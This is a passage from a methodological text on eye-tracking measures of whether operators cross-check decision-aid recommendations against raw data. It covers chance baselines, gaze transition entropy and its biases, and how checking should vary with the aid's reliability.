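| Per minute with a recommendation pending | 30 / 5 | 6 |
| Per minute of the whole session | 30 / 60 | 0.5 |

The rate per case falls if the aid gives recommendations in fewer cases, even if the operator checks each recommendation just as carefully. The rate per recommendation avoids this problem and is the easiest to interpret, since it is the average number of cross-checks before a decision. The two rates are identical when every case has exactly one recommendation.

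Rates per minute account for the extra time to look around in longer decisions, but they can be misleadingly low for people who read carefully. If two operators each make three cross-checks, but one takes twice as long to decide because they read the gauges more carefully, that operator's rate is half as high. A rate per minute of the whole session is rarely useful, because it also depends on how often the aid makes a recommendation. Papers should state which time period they used to calculate the rate.

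### How many cross-checks would happen by chance

An operator who looks at the gauges often will make many cross-checks even if the message has no effect on where they look next. To test for an effect, researchers need to know how many gaze shifts from the message to the gauges they should expect without one.

*Human Visual Sampling Processes* (Senders, Carbonell and Ward, 1969) described a simple model in which a pilot's gaze moves to the next instrument at random, with a probability equal to that instrument's share of fixations. The model's predictions were close enough to the link values measured in flight to be useful for laying out instrument panels, and even closer in laboratory studies where the signals on the instruments were unrelated. Senders and colleagues expected pilots in a real aircraft to depart from the model after an abnormal reading, because they would then look at a related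 instrument to find out what was happening.

Ellis and Stark (1981), in *Pilot scanning patterns while viewing cockpit displays of traffic information*, compared a model of this kind with the eye movements of airline pilots judging traffic situations. The pilots' transitions differed reliably from the model's predictions, and every pilot's gaze was more predictable than chance would produce. But the model's pattern correlated well with the pilots', and Ellis and Stark called it "surprisingly good". Cao and Sweetser credit them with formalising the analysis of gaze as a first-order Markov process, in which the probability of the next area depends only on the current one. The transition matrix describes such a process.

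If the random model comes this close, then a large part of any cross-check count may simply reflect how often people visit each area. Analysts can estimate that part from the same record. The model of Senders and colleagues lets the same instrument come up twice in a row, which can't happen with dwells. So when gaze leaves R, the analyst has to exclude R and share the remaining probability among the other areas:

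expected probability of going from R to raw data = p(D) / (1 − p(R))

Here p(D) is the share of all dwells on raw data (D1 and D2 combined), and p(R) is the share on the message. The table applies this to two invented operators who each make 200 dwells in a session.

| | Operator X | Operator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Dwells on the message | 60 | 60 |
| Dwells on raw data | 50 | 98 |
| Dwells elsewhere | 90 | 42 |
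| Moves from the message to raw data | 30 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Observed probability | 50% | 60% |
| Expected by chance | 36% | 70% |

Y moves from the message to the gauges 36 times and X does so 30 times. Chance alone would produce 42 such moves for Y, who looks at the gauges very often, and about 21 for X. X seems to look at the gauges in response to the message, while Y seems to look at them regardless of it. Y isn't necessarily checking less than X, since someone who already has the gauge readings in mind may not need to look again.

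The formula is uninformative for A and B because neither sequence includes O. Every move away from the message has to go to a gauge, so the expected probability is 100%. For C, the formula gives 3/8, or about 38%, but C contains only one move away from the message, which is far too little evidence to compare with any percentage.

The formula is also only an approximation, because a chain that chose areas this way would not exactly reproduce the visit shares the analyst started with. The error is largest when one area receives nearly half the dwells. A more exact method is to shuffle the person's dwells thousands of times, discard any order that puts the same area twice in a row, and count the cross-checks in each remaining order. The analyst can then compare the real count with these counts to see how unusual it is.

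Neither method accounts for screen layout. People may look from the message to a gauge because the two are next to each other. Fitts and colleagues warned that the arrangement of their instruments had probably influenced the link values, and that a different panel might produce different ones. A count above chance is therefore weak evidence of checking by itself. It is more convincing if the excess changes between two conditions with the same layout.

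### What a return glance means

Suppose an operator reads the message, looks at the temperature gauge and looks back at the message. The obvious interpretation is that they are comparing the two, but they may have looked back because they forgot which pump the message named, or because they wanted to scroll the message, close it or find the button.

Rereading can be part of a real comparison, since people have to remember one thing while they look at the other. But a long or confusing message will cause more return glances without any extra checking. When researchers compare two versions of an aid, they should keep the messages about equally long and easy to remember, or a wordier explanation may seem to make people more careful. Returns to operate the interface are easier to identify, because researchers can give the controls their own area, log clicks and set aside any return that ends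 in one.

A study of dentists shows how hard it can be to separate these explanations. Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues (2024), in *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, tracked the gaze of 22 dentists as they looked for tooth decay on X-rays. For half of the images, the dentists could use an AI tool that listed its findings in a panel beside the X-ray and marked them on the image. With the tool available, gaze moved from the X-ray to the findings panel 896 times and back 912 times, across 179 recordings. Without it, gaze moved from the X-ray to the same part of the screen 127 times and back 131 times, across 170 recordings.

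That is about 10.1 moves per recording with AI and 1.5 without, a ratio of nearly seven to one. Recordings with AI also tended to be longer, with a median of 109 seconds against 87, so the ratio per minute is smaller, at roughly five to one. The difference alone does not show that the dentists were checking the AI's findings against the X-ray.

Some of the extra moves were probably checks, but the comparison can't show how many. Without AI, the panel was blank, so the 1.5 moves per recording are a useful estimate of how often people look at that part of the screen for no particular reason. But people will look more at a panel with something in it, whether or not they check its contents. The dentists also had to operate the tool. They turned on the markings an average of 8.4 times, using a small button at the side, and they could edit the list of findings. Castner and colleagues treat the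 extra moves mainly as interruptions, and suggest putting the switch closer to the X-ray to shorten them.

The count may also miss the most direct form of checking. When the AI's markings are on the X-ray, a dentist can compare them with the tooth underneath without looking away from the image, so the tracker records no transition. Any aid that draws its recommendation on top of the raw data has this problem. Defining a separate area of interest for each marking would help only if the markings are far enough apart for the tracker to distinguish them, and even then a fixation on a marking is also a fixation on the evidence beneath it.

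Finally, the paper reports only totals across all dentists and no statistical test of the transitions, so a few dentists could account for much of the difference. A stronger design would show a recommendation in both conditions and vary only something that should affect checking. Han and colleagues' experiment came closer because both groups had AI advice and only one had the card of cues.

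## Computing transition entropy and knowing what it measures

A cross-check count uses only the cells of the transition matrix that connect the recommendation with the raw data. Transition entropy uses every cell and reduces the matrix to a single number for how hard it is to predict where gaze will go next. This lets the analyst avoid deciding beforehand which transitions matter. However, some transitions matter more than others in a study of checking, and entropy doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

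### Entropy from the beginning

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 as a measure of uncertainty. It is based on the surprise of each possible outcome, which is −log2 p for an outcome with probability p and is measured in bits. An outcome that is certain has a surprise of 0 bits, one with a probability of 50% has 1 bit, and one with a probability of 25% has 2 bits.

Entropy is the average surprise over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an operator who looks away from the message goes to the flow gauge 90% of the time and to the temperature gauge 10% of the time. A move to the flow gauge carries 0.15 bits of surprise and one to the temperature gauge carries 3.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. If the operator chose each gauge half the time, the entropy would be 1 bit, the highest possible value for two outcomes. For n outcomes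 the maximum is log2 n, so it is 2 bits for four areas.

Stationary gaze entropy applies this calculation to where people look, and gaze transition entropy applies it to where they look next:

SGE = −Σ p(i) log2 p(i)

GTE = −Σ p(i) Σ p(j|i) log2 p(j|i)

Here p(i) is the share of looking that falls in area i, and p(j|i) is the probability that gaze in area i goes to area j next, given by the row percentages of the transition matrix. To compute GTE, the analyst calculates the entropy of each row, counting empty cells as zero, and then averages the results, giving more weight to the areas that gaze leaves more often.

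*Saccade Amplitude and Pupil Diameter Information Channels* traces the idea to Ellis and Stark, who calculated this kind of entropy from a transition matrix. Krejtz and colleagues gave SGE and GTE their current form in 2015, and most later studies start from their method. The usual interpretation comes from Shiferaw, Downey and Crewther (2019), in *A review of gaze entropy as a measure of visual scanning efficiency*. They treat SGE as the overall spread of gaze and propose GTE as a measure of how efficiently a person scans. They wrote the review partly because it was unclear which aspects of scanning these entropies measured.

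### Three sequences, three scores

The sequences A, B and C from the transition counts make a useful test. In the matrix for B, the operator leaves the message three times, twice for the flow gauge and once for the temperature gauge, so row R has an entropy of 0.92 bits. Row D1 is also split two to one and has the same entropy. Row D2 is split evenly and has an entropy of 1 bit. Three of the eight transitions start from R, three from D1 and two from D2, so the weighted average is:

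3/8 × 0.92 + 3/8 × 0.92 + 2/8 × 1 = 0.94 bits

In C, every move from the message or a gauge leads to O, the area for everything else, so those rows have zero entropy. Row O has four moves, two to the flow gauge and one each to the message and the temperature gauge, which gives 1.5 bits. Half of all transitions start from O, so the GTE is 0.75 bits.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGE, from shares of dwells | 0.99 bits | 1.53 bits | 1.66 bits |
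| GTE, rows weighted by outgoing transitions | 0 bits | 0.94 bits | 0.75 bits |
| Cross-checks | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Coverage | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A makes the most cross-checks. Its GTE is zero because where A is looking always determines where A will look next. C never moves directly between the message and a gauge, yet its GTE is not far below B's. C also has the highest SGE, mostly because it spends time looking at an area that contains no evidence.

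GTE cannot show that A never reads the temperature gauge. An operator who always reads the message, then the flow gauge, then the temperature gauge, and then starts again has complete coverage on every round and also a GTE of zero. GTE measures how predictable the transitions are, and a fixed routine can be just as predictable when it covers all of the evidence as when it covers half.

B's score depends on how the analyst defines the areas. If the analyst merges the two gauges into one raw data area, B's sequence becomes R D R D R D R and its GTE falls to zero. With the gauges separate, about 0.34 of the 0.94 bits came from uncertainty about which gauge B would look at after the message, and the rest came from uncertainty about whether B would go from one gauge to the other or back to the message. B always looked at a gauge after reading the message, so uncertainty about whether B would check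 the raw data added nothing to the score.

### Why entropy can't rank people by how much they check

The simplest display has only a recommendation (R) and one area of raw data (D). If the analyst merges consecutive fixations into dwells, the only possible transitions are from R to D and from D to R. Each row of the transition matrix then contains a single probability of 100%, so GTE is zero whether a person makes one cross-check or a hundred.

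Keeping self-transitions avoids the constant zero but creates another problem. Let s be the probability that the next fixation lands in the other area, and suppose that it is the same from R and from D. Each row then contains the probabilities s and 1 − s, so:

GTE = −s log2 s − (1 − s) log2 (1 − s)

Swapping s and 1 − s leaves the result unchanged. The table shows the effect of this for operators who each make 100 transitions, including self-transitions.

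| Probability of switching areas | Cross-checks | GTE |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.47 bits |
| 25% | 25 | 0.81 bits |
| 50% | 50 | 1 bit |
| 75% | 75 | 0.81 bits |
| 90% | 90 | 0.47 bits |

The operator who makes 10 cross-checks and the one who makes 90 get the same GTE, because a person who nearly always switches is as predictable as one who nearly always stays. More checking can therefore raise or lower GTE, depending on how often the person was already checking.

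People usually need several fixations to read a message, so most will switch areas on fewer than half of their fixations. In that range GTE rises with switching, so on a two-area display it could serve as a rough substitute for the cross-check rate. But the analyst already needs the cross-check count to fill in the matrix, and the count is easier to interpret.

Real recordings can also combine frequent switching with low entropy. Weng, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Modeling Learner–Technology Interaction Through Multilevel Gaze Transition Dynamics to Inform Usability*, analysed recordings of seven high school students working through an online biology lesson. The student who switched areas most often, at 3.48 times a second, had the lowest transition entropy (0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1). The two who switched least often, at 1.81 and 1.94 times a second, had the two highest values, 0.269 and 0.296.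 Measurement noise may explain part of this pattern, because Weng and colleagues counted a transition whenever consecutive gaze samples fell in different areas. A gaze point flickering across the border between two areas would therefore produce many highly predictable transitions.

### Low entropy can mean skill or neglect

Researchers have interpreted high and low values in quite different ways. In *Gaze Transitions when Learning with Multimedia*, Krejtz, Duchowski and colleagues tracked students learning to solve a puzzle from a text with a picture beside it. Entropy averaged 0.38 for students with an interactive simulation and 0.49 for those with a static illustration, and the researchers took the lower value as a sign of more careful study. *Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance* likewise treats low entropy in a cockpit as a sign of systematic scanning.

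In *Random Gazes, Telling Eyes* (2024), De Bruyne, De Leersnijder and colleagues had people assemble cables twice from printed instructions, and analysed data from six of the participants. Their median GTE fell from 0.378 on the first attempt to 0.327 on the second, when they knew the task. If people who check an aid's recommendations every day also settle into a routine, their GTE could fall over a study even if they check just as much.

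*Stationary gaze entropy predicts lane departure events in sleep-deprived drivers* (Shiferaw, Downey and colleagues, 2018) links higher entropy to worse performance. Nine people drove a real car on a closed track, once after a normal night's sleep and once after a night without sleep. Without sleep, their gaze was more varied, with higher SGE and GTE, but they took in less, with fixations falling from 77 to 61 a minute. They also left their lane nearly four times as often.

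*Beyond the first glance* (Sánchez Pacheco, Nolte and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in 53 people who explored a virtual city. Higher GTE predicted more accurate memory of where buildings stood. Varied looking makes sense when learning an unfamiliar city, where almost any building might be useful. Checking a pump diagnosis is different, because two particular gauges settle the question and looking elsewhere doesn't help. A researcher who finds a change in GTE therefore has to look at the matrix to see which transitions became more or less common before calling it a change in checking.

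Transition entropy may not measure checking if the areas are too large. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, studied people doing three tasks at once, one of which had an automated warning light that was 70% reliable. They treated each task as one area, so the warning light and the gauges it monitored were in the same area. A cross-check, meaning a look from the light to a gauge, therefore did not count as a transition, and their gaze transition entropy describes how people moved between tasks.

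### One name for several formulas

Papers that report GTE don't always compute the same thing, and the differences are large enough to change the order in which people rank.

Some studies keep self-transitions in the matrix and others remove them. De Bruyne and colleagues computed entropy both ways from the same recordings. Removing self-transitions raised the median entropy from 0.378 to 0.558 on the first attempt and from 0.327 to 0.531 on the second. The range across people also narrowed, from 0.285–0.489 to 0.520–0.590.

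They give the example A-A-A-B-C-D, where each letter is an area. The only uncertainty is whether gaze will stay in the first area or leave, so removing self-transitions brings the entropy to zero. The choice also affected one of their findings. On steps where people hesitated the first time but not the second, GTE fell detectably only when self-transitions were included.

When self-transitions are included, entropy also depends on how the software defines a fixation. Researchers have to set thresholds for speed, spread or duration, and there is no consensus on the right values (Laborde, Roques and colleagues, 2025, *Vision toolkit part 2. features and metrics for assessing oculomotor signal*). If one setting splits a long look at the message into two fixations and another splits it into three, the number of self-transitions doubles from one to two. Merging fixations into dwells removes most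 of this dependence.

The weights p(i) also vary between studies. De Bruyne and colleagues follow Krejtz's method and calculate them from the transition matrix, as the share of visits each area would receive in the long run if gaze kept following those probabilities. *The effects of task difficulty on gaze behaviour during landing* uses each area's share of fixations. Weng and colleagues use each area's share of gaze time, and *Action capability constrains visuo‐motor complexity during planning and performance in on‐sight climbing* does the same with fixation durations. Krejtz and colleagues' puzzle study used a simplified entropy that leaves out the long-run shares.

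The choice of weights greatly affects C's GTE, because row O is the only row with any entropy. Weighting by outgoing transitions gives O half the weight and a GTE of 0.75 bits. If C spent only 10% of viewing time on O, weighting by time would give 0.15 bits for the same sequence of moves. Outgoing transitions are the most natural weights for a study of movement between areas, because each observed move then counts equally.

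A larger difference arises when researchers calculate the entropy of pairs of areas instead of the entropy of the next area given the current one. In *Predicting Turn-Taking Outcomes in Multi-Party Conversation*, Dourado, Haddad and colleagues (2026) tracked gaze in four-person conversations and defined GTE as −Σ p(i,j) log2 p(i,j), where p(i,j) is the share of all transitions that go from i to j. *Gaze Information Channel in Van Gogh's Paintings* explains that the entropy of pairs equals SGE plus conditional GTE, provided all three use the same p(i). The entropy of pairs therefore rises when gaze spreads over more areas, even if each move is completely predictable.

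Many papers then divide the entropy by its theoretical maximum to get a score between 0 and 1. If the matrix includes self-transitions, gaze can go to any of n areas and the maximum is log2 n. Without self-transitions, gaze can go to only n − 1 areas, so the maximum is log2(n − 1), which Weng and colleagues use. Dividing by log2 n instead would give completely random gaze among four areas a score of 0.79 rather than 1. The two maximums are almost the same for the 34 areas used by De Bruyne and colleagues, but they differ more with the few areas typical of a checking study.

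| Formula, without self-transitions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next area given the current one | 0 bits | 0.94 bits | 0.75 bits |
| The same, divided by log2 4 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| The same, divided by log2 3 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Entropy of pairs | 1 bit | 2.5 bits | 2.5 bits |

B scores higher than C on the first three lines and exactly the same on the fourth. The analyst also has to decide whether n includes areas that a person never looked at. B never looks at O, so counting only visited areas would reduce the maximum to log2 2, or 1 bit, and raise B's normalised score to 0.94. Using the same n for everyone is better, because otherwise ignoring an area raises a person's score. A paper should give the full formula, including the treatment of self-transitions, the weights and the divisor.

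### Short records look too predictable

A short record makes gaze seem more regular than it is, because some less common moves haven't happened yet. If an operator looks away from the temperature gauge only once, that move has an observed probability of 100% and the gauge's row of the transition matrix has zero entropy, even if the operator would have looked somewhere else the next time.

The size of the error is roughly:

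shortfall in GTE ≈ (filled cells − filled rows) / (2N ln 2) bits

N is the number of transitions, the filled cells are the moves the person sometimes makes, and the filled rows are the areas they sometimes leave. The formula follows from George Miller's 1955 approximation that an ordinary entropy estimate is too low by about (number of outcomes − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits. GTE is the entropy of pairs minus the entropy of starting areas. Pairs have one outcome per filled cell and starting areas have one per filled row, so subtracting the shortfall for starting areas from the shortfall for pairs gives the formula.

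Four areas without self-transitions give up to 12 filled cells in four rows.

| Transitions in the record | Approximate shortfall |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 bits |
| 20 | 0.29 bits |
| 50 | 0.12 bits |
| 200 | 0.03 bits |

The approximation slightly underestimates the shortfall for very short records. If gaze moved completely at random and left each of the four areas exactly five times, the average shortfall would be 0.35 bits, not the 0.29 bits the approximation gives.

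If an operator makes 20 transitions in one condition and 200 in another, choosing where to look in exactly the same way, GTE will be about 0.26 bits higher in the second condition. Anything that makes people look for longer can therefore seem to make their gaze less predictable. Averaging over many short cases doesn't help, because the estimate for each one is too low. Here too, it is better to pool each person's cases within a condition and then compute a single GTE.

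Dourado and colleagues' three-second windows are an extreme example. Their seven gaze states allow 42 different transitions, for a maximum pair entropy of 5.4 bits. But a window with four transitions has a pair entropy of at most 2 bits, which it reaches whenever all four are different. In windows this short, the score largely reflects how many times the person looked somewhere else. Dourado and colleagues mention that gaze often stayed on one target for longer than the window, which leaves no transitions to analyse.

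### Making records comparable

The simplest remedy is to compare records with the same number of transitions. Wollstadt, Hasenjäger and Wiebel-Herboth (2020), in *Quantifying the predictability of visual scanpaths using Active Information Storage*, did this by discarding fixations from the start of longer trials. Sánchez Pacheco and colleagues compared 30-second windows before and after each encounter with a virtual person. Windows of equal duration help, but someone who looks around faster will still make more transitions, so the analyst should also check the counts. In a checking study, discarding the start of a case can remove the first look at the raw data, which may be the most important.

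Resampling uses more of the record. For trials with more than nine fixations, *Overt Attention and Context Factors* drew nine at random 100 times and averaged the resulting entropies. *Active vision in immersive, 360° real-world environments* did the same with 24 fixations. Both studies measured how widely fixations were spread, which doesn't depend on order. Drawing individual fixations would not work for GTE, because it would pair looks that didn't follow one another. The analyst can instead draw whole transitions, each with its starting area and destination, for example 50 from each person. The estimates will still be too low, but by more similar amounts across people.

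A correction is meant to remove the bias itself. The simplest one adds the approximate shortfall back to the estimate, but it works poorly when the record is very short. B has six filled cells, three filled rows and eight transitions, so the correction adds 0.27 bits and raises B's GTE to 1.21 bits. That exceeds the 1-bit maximum for moves among the three areas B visited. A gets no correction, because the formula can't account for moves that A might make but hasn't made yet.

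Sánchez Pacheco and colleagues used a more sophisticated method, the Chao–Shen estimator, which uses the number of transitions that occurred only once to estimate how many others the record missed. If S1 is that number and N is the total number of transitions recorded, the observed types of transition have an estimated combined probability of 1 − S1/N. The method multiplies the observed probabilities by this value and gives rare transitions extra weight.

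Row R of B has two moves to one gauge and one to the other. The Chao–Shen estimator raises its entropy from 0.92 to 1.54 bits, which is close to the maximum for three destinations and a very large adjustment to base on three moves. In row D2, each of the two moves occurred only once, so the estimated share is zero and the calculation fails unless the analyst adds another rule. Corrections are useful for records of moderate length, but they can't supply the information missing from a short one.

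Some studies instead set a minimum number of transitions or fixations. Weng and colleagues calculated GTE only for lesson slides on which a student had made at least 10 transitions, and De Bruyne and colleagues dropped steps with fewer than 10 fixations. These limits exclude the worst cases, but with 10 transitions the estimate can still be more than half a bit too low. Using fewer areas also helps. According to *Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving*, adding areas leaves more rows and cells empty, which makes entropy estimates unstable. For a checking study, four or five areas based on the list of necessary readings will usually be better than a fine grid.

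Whichever remedy researchers choose, they should report the number of transitions per person in each condition. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a difference in GTE reflects a change in where people looked next or only in how long they kept looking.

### Entropy in real time

A system that calculated gaze transition entropy (GTE) while someone worked could, in principle, warn them when their scanning changed. It would have to use a recent window of gaze data, and the window's length would affect the entropy value. De Bruyne and colleagues call the choice of time window the most critical challenge for real-time GTE.

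*Real-Time 2nd-Order Gaze Metrics* (Duchowski, Krejtz and Krejtz, 2024) presents a version of transition entropy that updates continuously and handles cases where a person looks at one area for a long time or looks outside all of them. Its results still depend on how much recent gaze data the system keeps. *Real-Time Mobile Transition Matrix Entropy Based on Eye and Head Movements* (Krejtz, Hughes and colleagues) adapts the measure for people who are moving around. It divides an imaginary sphere around the person into plates of equal size and treats each plate as an area. Researchers then don't have to define areas by hand, but the matrix no longer shows whether the person looked at a recommendation or at the evidence for it.

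Evidence that the basic measure gives repeatable results is mixed. Krejtz and colleagues introduced the method in a study of paintings, where transition entropy differed between people who recognised a painting and people who didn't. Weng and colleagues point out that the difference was significant for only one of the six grid sizes tried. *Evaluating the efficacy of real time gaze transition entropy* showed distorted images of famous artworks and landmarks to 32 people and did not reproduce the earlier result. It was not an exact replication, because its images were more varied.

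The main obstacle to using transition entropy to detect checking is that each decision produces too little gaze data. An operator who makes three cross-checks before deciding on a recommendation produces only a handful of transitions, too few for a stable estimate. A longer window would include gaze from earlier cases, which would be little evidence of whether the operator had checked the current one. A system could instead track which of the necessary gauges the operator had not yet looked at, and this measure would be available from the first second.

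### Looking further back than one step

GTE also assumes that only the current area helps to predict the next one. For example, an operator might look at the message, the flow gauge, the message again and the temperature gauge, and keep repeating that cycle. From the message, gaze goes to each gauge half the time, so row R has an entropy of 1 bit and the GTE is 0.5 bits. But someone who also knew which gauge the operator looked at last could predict every move.

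Wollstadt and colleagues propose active information storage (AIS) to deal with this. It measures how much a person's previous fixations reveal about the next one:

AIS = entropy of the next area − entropy of the next area given the past

If the past includes only the current area, AIS is SGE minus GTE. The method can also include earlier fixations, adding each one only if a statistical test shows that it improves the prediction. For the operator in the example, the entropy of the next area is 1.5 bits. AIS is 1 bit when the past includes only the current area and 1.5 bits when it also includes the area before that, which leaves no uncertainty about the next area.

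They tested the method on 10 people looking for the difference between two nearly identical photographs. In 74% of trials, at least one fixation before the current one helped to predict the next. They also report that Krejtz and colleagues tested the one-step assumption when they introduced GTE and found that it held in most but not all cases. Few later studies have repeated that test.

AIS is hard to estimate from a short record. With four areas, the last five fixations can form 1,024 sequences, far more than such a record could sample, and including too many past fixations inflates the estimate. AIS also can't exceed the entropy of the next area, so it may fall simply because people are looking at fewer areas. Wollstadt and colleagues therefore divide AIS by that entropy, and argue that studies comparing GTE between conditions need the same adjustment.

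The adjusted score still measures regularity. The operator who alternates between the two gauges, returning to the message each time, scores 100%. A also scores 100%, but alternates between the message and the flow gauge and never reads the only gauge that could expose a false alarm.

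## Comparing aids of different reliability

If people look at the raw data half as often with a 95% reliable aid as with a 50% reliable one, they may have become complacent, or they may have dropped checks that weren't worth making. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that people are complacent only if they sample the data less often than an optimal observer would. *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012) cites this argument as a reason to judge operators mainly by how they monitor, rather than only by how many faults they detect. To compare two aids, researchers therefore need to estimate how often an optimal observer would check the raw data with each one.

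### How much checking is worthwhile

Suppose that a check takes 2 points' worth of an operator's time and effort and always exposes a wrong recommendation, and that accepting a wrong recommendation loses the operator 100 points. If r is the aid's reliability, accepting without checking loses an average of 100 × (1 − r) points per case. Checking is worthwhile when this average exceeds 2 points, which is when reliability is below 98%.

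| Reliability | Average cost of accepting unchecked | Cost of a check | Points saved by checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| 90% | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 98% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 99% | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The operator scores best here by checking every recommendation from an aid that is less than 98% reliable and none from a more reliable one, so any drop in checking as reliability rises from 50% to 95% is unwarranted. But the drop may not lower the score much, because skipping 40% of the checks loses an average of 1.2 points per case at 95% reliability, compared with 19.2 points at 50%.

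The break-even point moves with the costs, and with how well people check:

break-even reliability = 1 − c / (d × L)

Here c is the loss from making a check, L is the loss from accepting an error, and d is the probability that a check exposes an error. If checks expose only half of the errors, the break-even reliability falls from 98% to 96%. If checks expose every error but each one loses the operator 10 points because other urgent work has to wait, the break-even falls to 90%, and the operator is right to stop checking an aid that is 95% reliable.

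Researchers can set how much errors and time count by awarding participants points and deducting some for each error and for time spent. Otherwise, people weigh effort against errors in their own ways, and researchers can only guess the reliability at which checking stops being worthwhile for each person. Group averages can also make abrupt changes look gradual. If every participant abruptly stops checking, but each at a different level of reliability, average checking will fall gradually as reliability increases.

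Operators also have to act on how reliable they believe the aid is. Onnasch and colleagues asked participants to estimate the reliability of their alarm system. Participants whose alarms were 68.75% or 75% reliable gave accurate estimates on average, but those whose alarms were 87.5% and 93.75% reliable underestimated them, at 80.1% and 87.1%. If the break-even reliability were 90%, the 93.75% reliable alarms would not be worth checking, but a participant who thought they were 87% reliable would be sensible to keep checking.

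People learn how reliable an unfamiliar aid is partly by checking it. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next recommendation is right after n correct ones and no wrong ones is (n + 1) / (n + 2), which reaches 98% when n is 48. An operator who starts with no idea how good the aid is, and never catches it in an error, should therefore check at least the first 48 recommendations and might reasonably stop after that. Checking can therefore fall over a session even if the operator is not complacent and the aid has not changed.

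Formal models differ on whether reliability should have any effect on how people look for information. *Automation reliability and decision strategy* (2018) models how people search for information at different levels of reliability and concludes that adapting the strategy makes sense. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns costs to attention in a flight simulation with one automated task and finds that the best sampling strategy is the same however reliable the automation is.

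Both conclusions can be right, depending on what the operator has to achieve. Someone who must catch every failure within 10 seconds has to look at least every 10 seconds, whether failures come once a minute or once an hour. Reliability matters when the operator is allowed to miss some failures in exchange for looking less. Applying the sampling model to earlier data gave a higher estimated cost of monitoring for people with constant, highly reliable automation. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, which is inconsistent with complacency, according to the article.

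### Alarms and silences

An aid's overall reliability can be a poor guide to any particular output. Imagine an alarm system that gives the right answer in 95% of cases, both when there is a fault and when there isn't, in a plant where 2% of cases involve a fault. Out of 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| Output | Fault present | No fault | Output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 19 | 49 | 28% |
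| No alarm | 1 | 931 | 99.9% |

With a 98% break-even, the operator should check all 68 alarms and none of the 932 silences. Another aid could also be 95% reliable but never raise a false alarm, so all its errors would be missed faults. The operator would never need to check its alarms, and only checks made during its silences could be useful.

In their experiment, Onnasch and colleagues varied reliability only by changing how many faults the system missed, so participants had no reason to verify an alarm. Their extra looks at the gauges were to check for faults that the aid had not reported. While no alarm is active, an analyst can count moves between the aid and the gauges only if the display shows something like a "system normal" message, which is itself a recommendation to do nothing.

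The type of error also affects performance. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), people overlooked faults that the automation missed about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Researchers who vary reliability should therefore keep the mix of errors constant and report how often each kind of output was correct.

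### Experiments in which people looked less at a reliable aid

In an experiment published in 2019, Lu and Sarter had participants search six video feeds from drones for targets, with help from automation that was 95% or 50% reliable. They also varied whether participants received information about the reliability. As expected, participants looked at the less reliable automation more often and spent longer looking at it. The reliability information affected how they searched, including how far their eyes jumped. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, cite the experiment as evidence that eye tracking can be used to infer trust.

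Visits and viewing time show that people gave the unreliable automation more attention, but they don't measure how often people compared its output with the video. A reliability of 50% is also extreme. If an aid answers a yes-or-no question and is right half the time, its answer may be no more informative than a coin toss. People then have to search the video themselves, and would look at it even if they never consulted the aid.

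Onnasch and colleagues used less extreme reliability levels. They assigned 65 engineering students to five groups of 13, who steered a cursor, managed fuel tanks and watched four gauges for faults. Four groups had a gauge alarm that was 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% reliable, and the fifth had no alarm. The researchers treated each task as one area and calculated its share of viewing time and fixations over three 10-minute blocks.

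In the two groups with the most reliable alarms, the gauges' share of viewing time stayed low. With a 75% reliable alarm, it was somewhat higher but also stable. With a 68.75% reliable alarm, it rose from block to block, much as it did in the group without an alarm. Onnasch and colleagues conclude that an alarm stops saving its users any attention somewhere between 68.75% and 75% reliability. After a meta-analysis of 22 studies, Wickens and Dixon proposed a similar cut-off of about 70%, below which people performed worse with automation than without it.

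One aim of the experiment was to learn whether people adjust their reliance in proportion to an aid's reliability or simply decide whether to rely on it. The viewing times look more like an all-or-nothing decision, although the 75% group's times were intermediate, which suggests some gradual adjustment. Group averages cannot show whether individuals made an all-or-nothing decision.

Unlike the other index, the share of fixations on the gauges showed no detectable effect of reliability. It rose from 30% in the first two blocks to 34% in the last. A researcher who had used only this index would have concluded that people monitored the gauges equally regardless of the alarm's reliability. For the steering task, both indices differed by reliability, and people with the most reliable alarm gave the task the most attention.

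Detection rates were even less informative than the gaze data. From the least to the most reliable alarm, the groups caught 75%, 71%, 58% and 51% of the faults that their alarm missed, but the differences were not statistically significant. The most reliable alarm missed one fault per block, so the 51% is based on 39 missed faults, or three per person. Gaze data, by contrast, accumulate throughout the session, including the long stretches when the aid makes no mistakes.

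In *When automation fails*, Stasch and Mack measured more indices in a similar simulation. Forty-eight people did four tasks at once while the computer steered reliably, steered but failed half the time, or left the steering to the participant. The table gives averages across two sets of instructions about which tasks to prioritise.

| Measure | Reliable | Failing half the time | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
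| Fixations on the steering task | 234 | 465 | 476 |
| Switches between tasks | 367 | 469 | 485 |
| GTE between tasks | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Trust rating | 5.35 | 3.28 | – |

People looked at the steering task about half as often when the automation was reliable. They had to look at the task to steer whenever the automation failed, so the extra looks with unreliable automation can't all be counted as checks. If looking depended only on the need to steer, the middle condition should have had about 355 fixations, halfway between the other two, but it had 465. Some of the additional 110 may have been looks to see whether the automation was still working, though this is a rough calculation.

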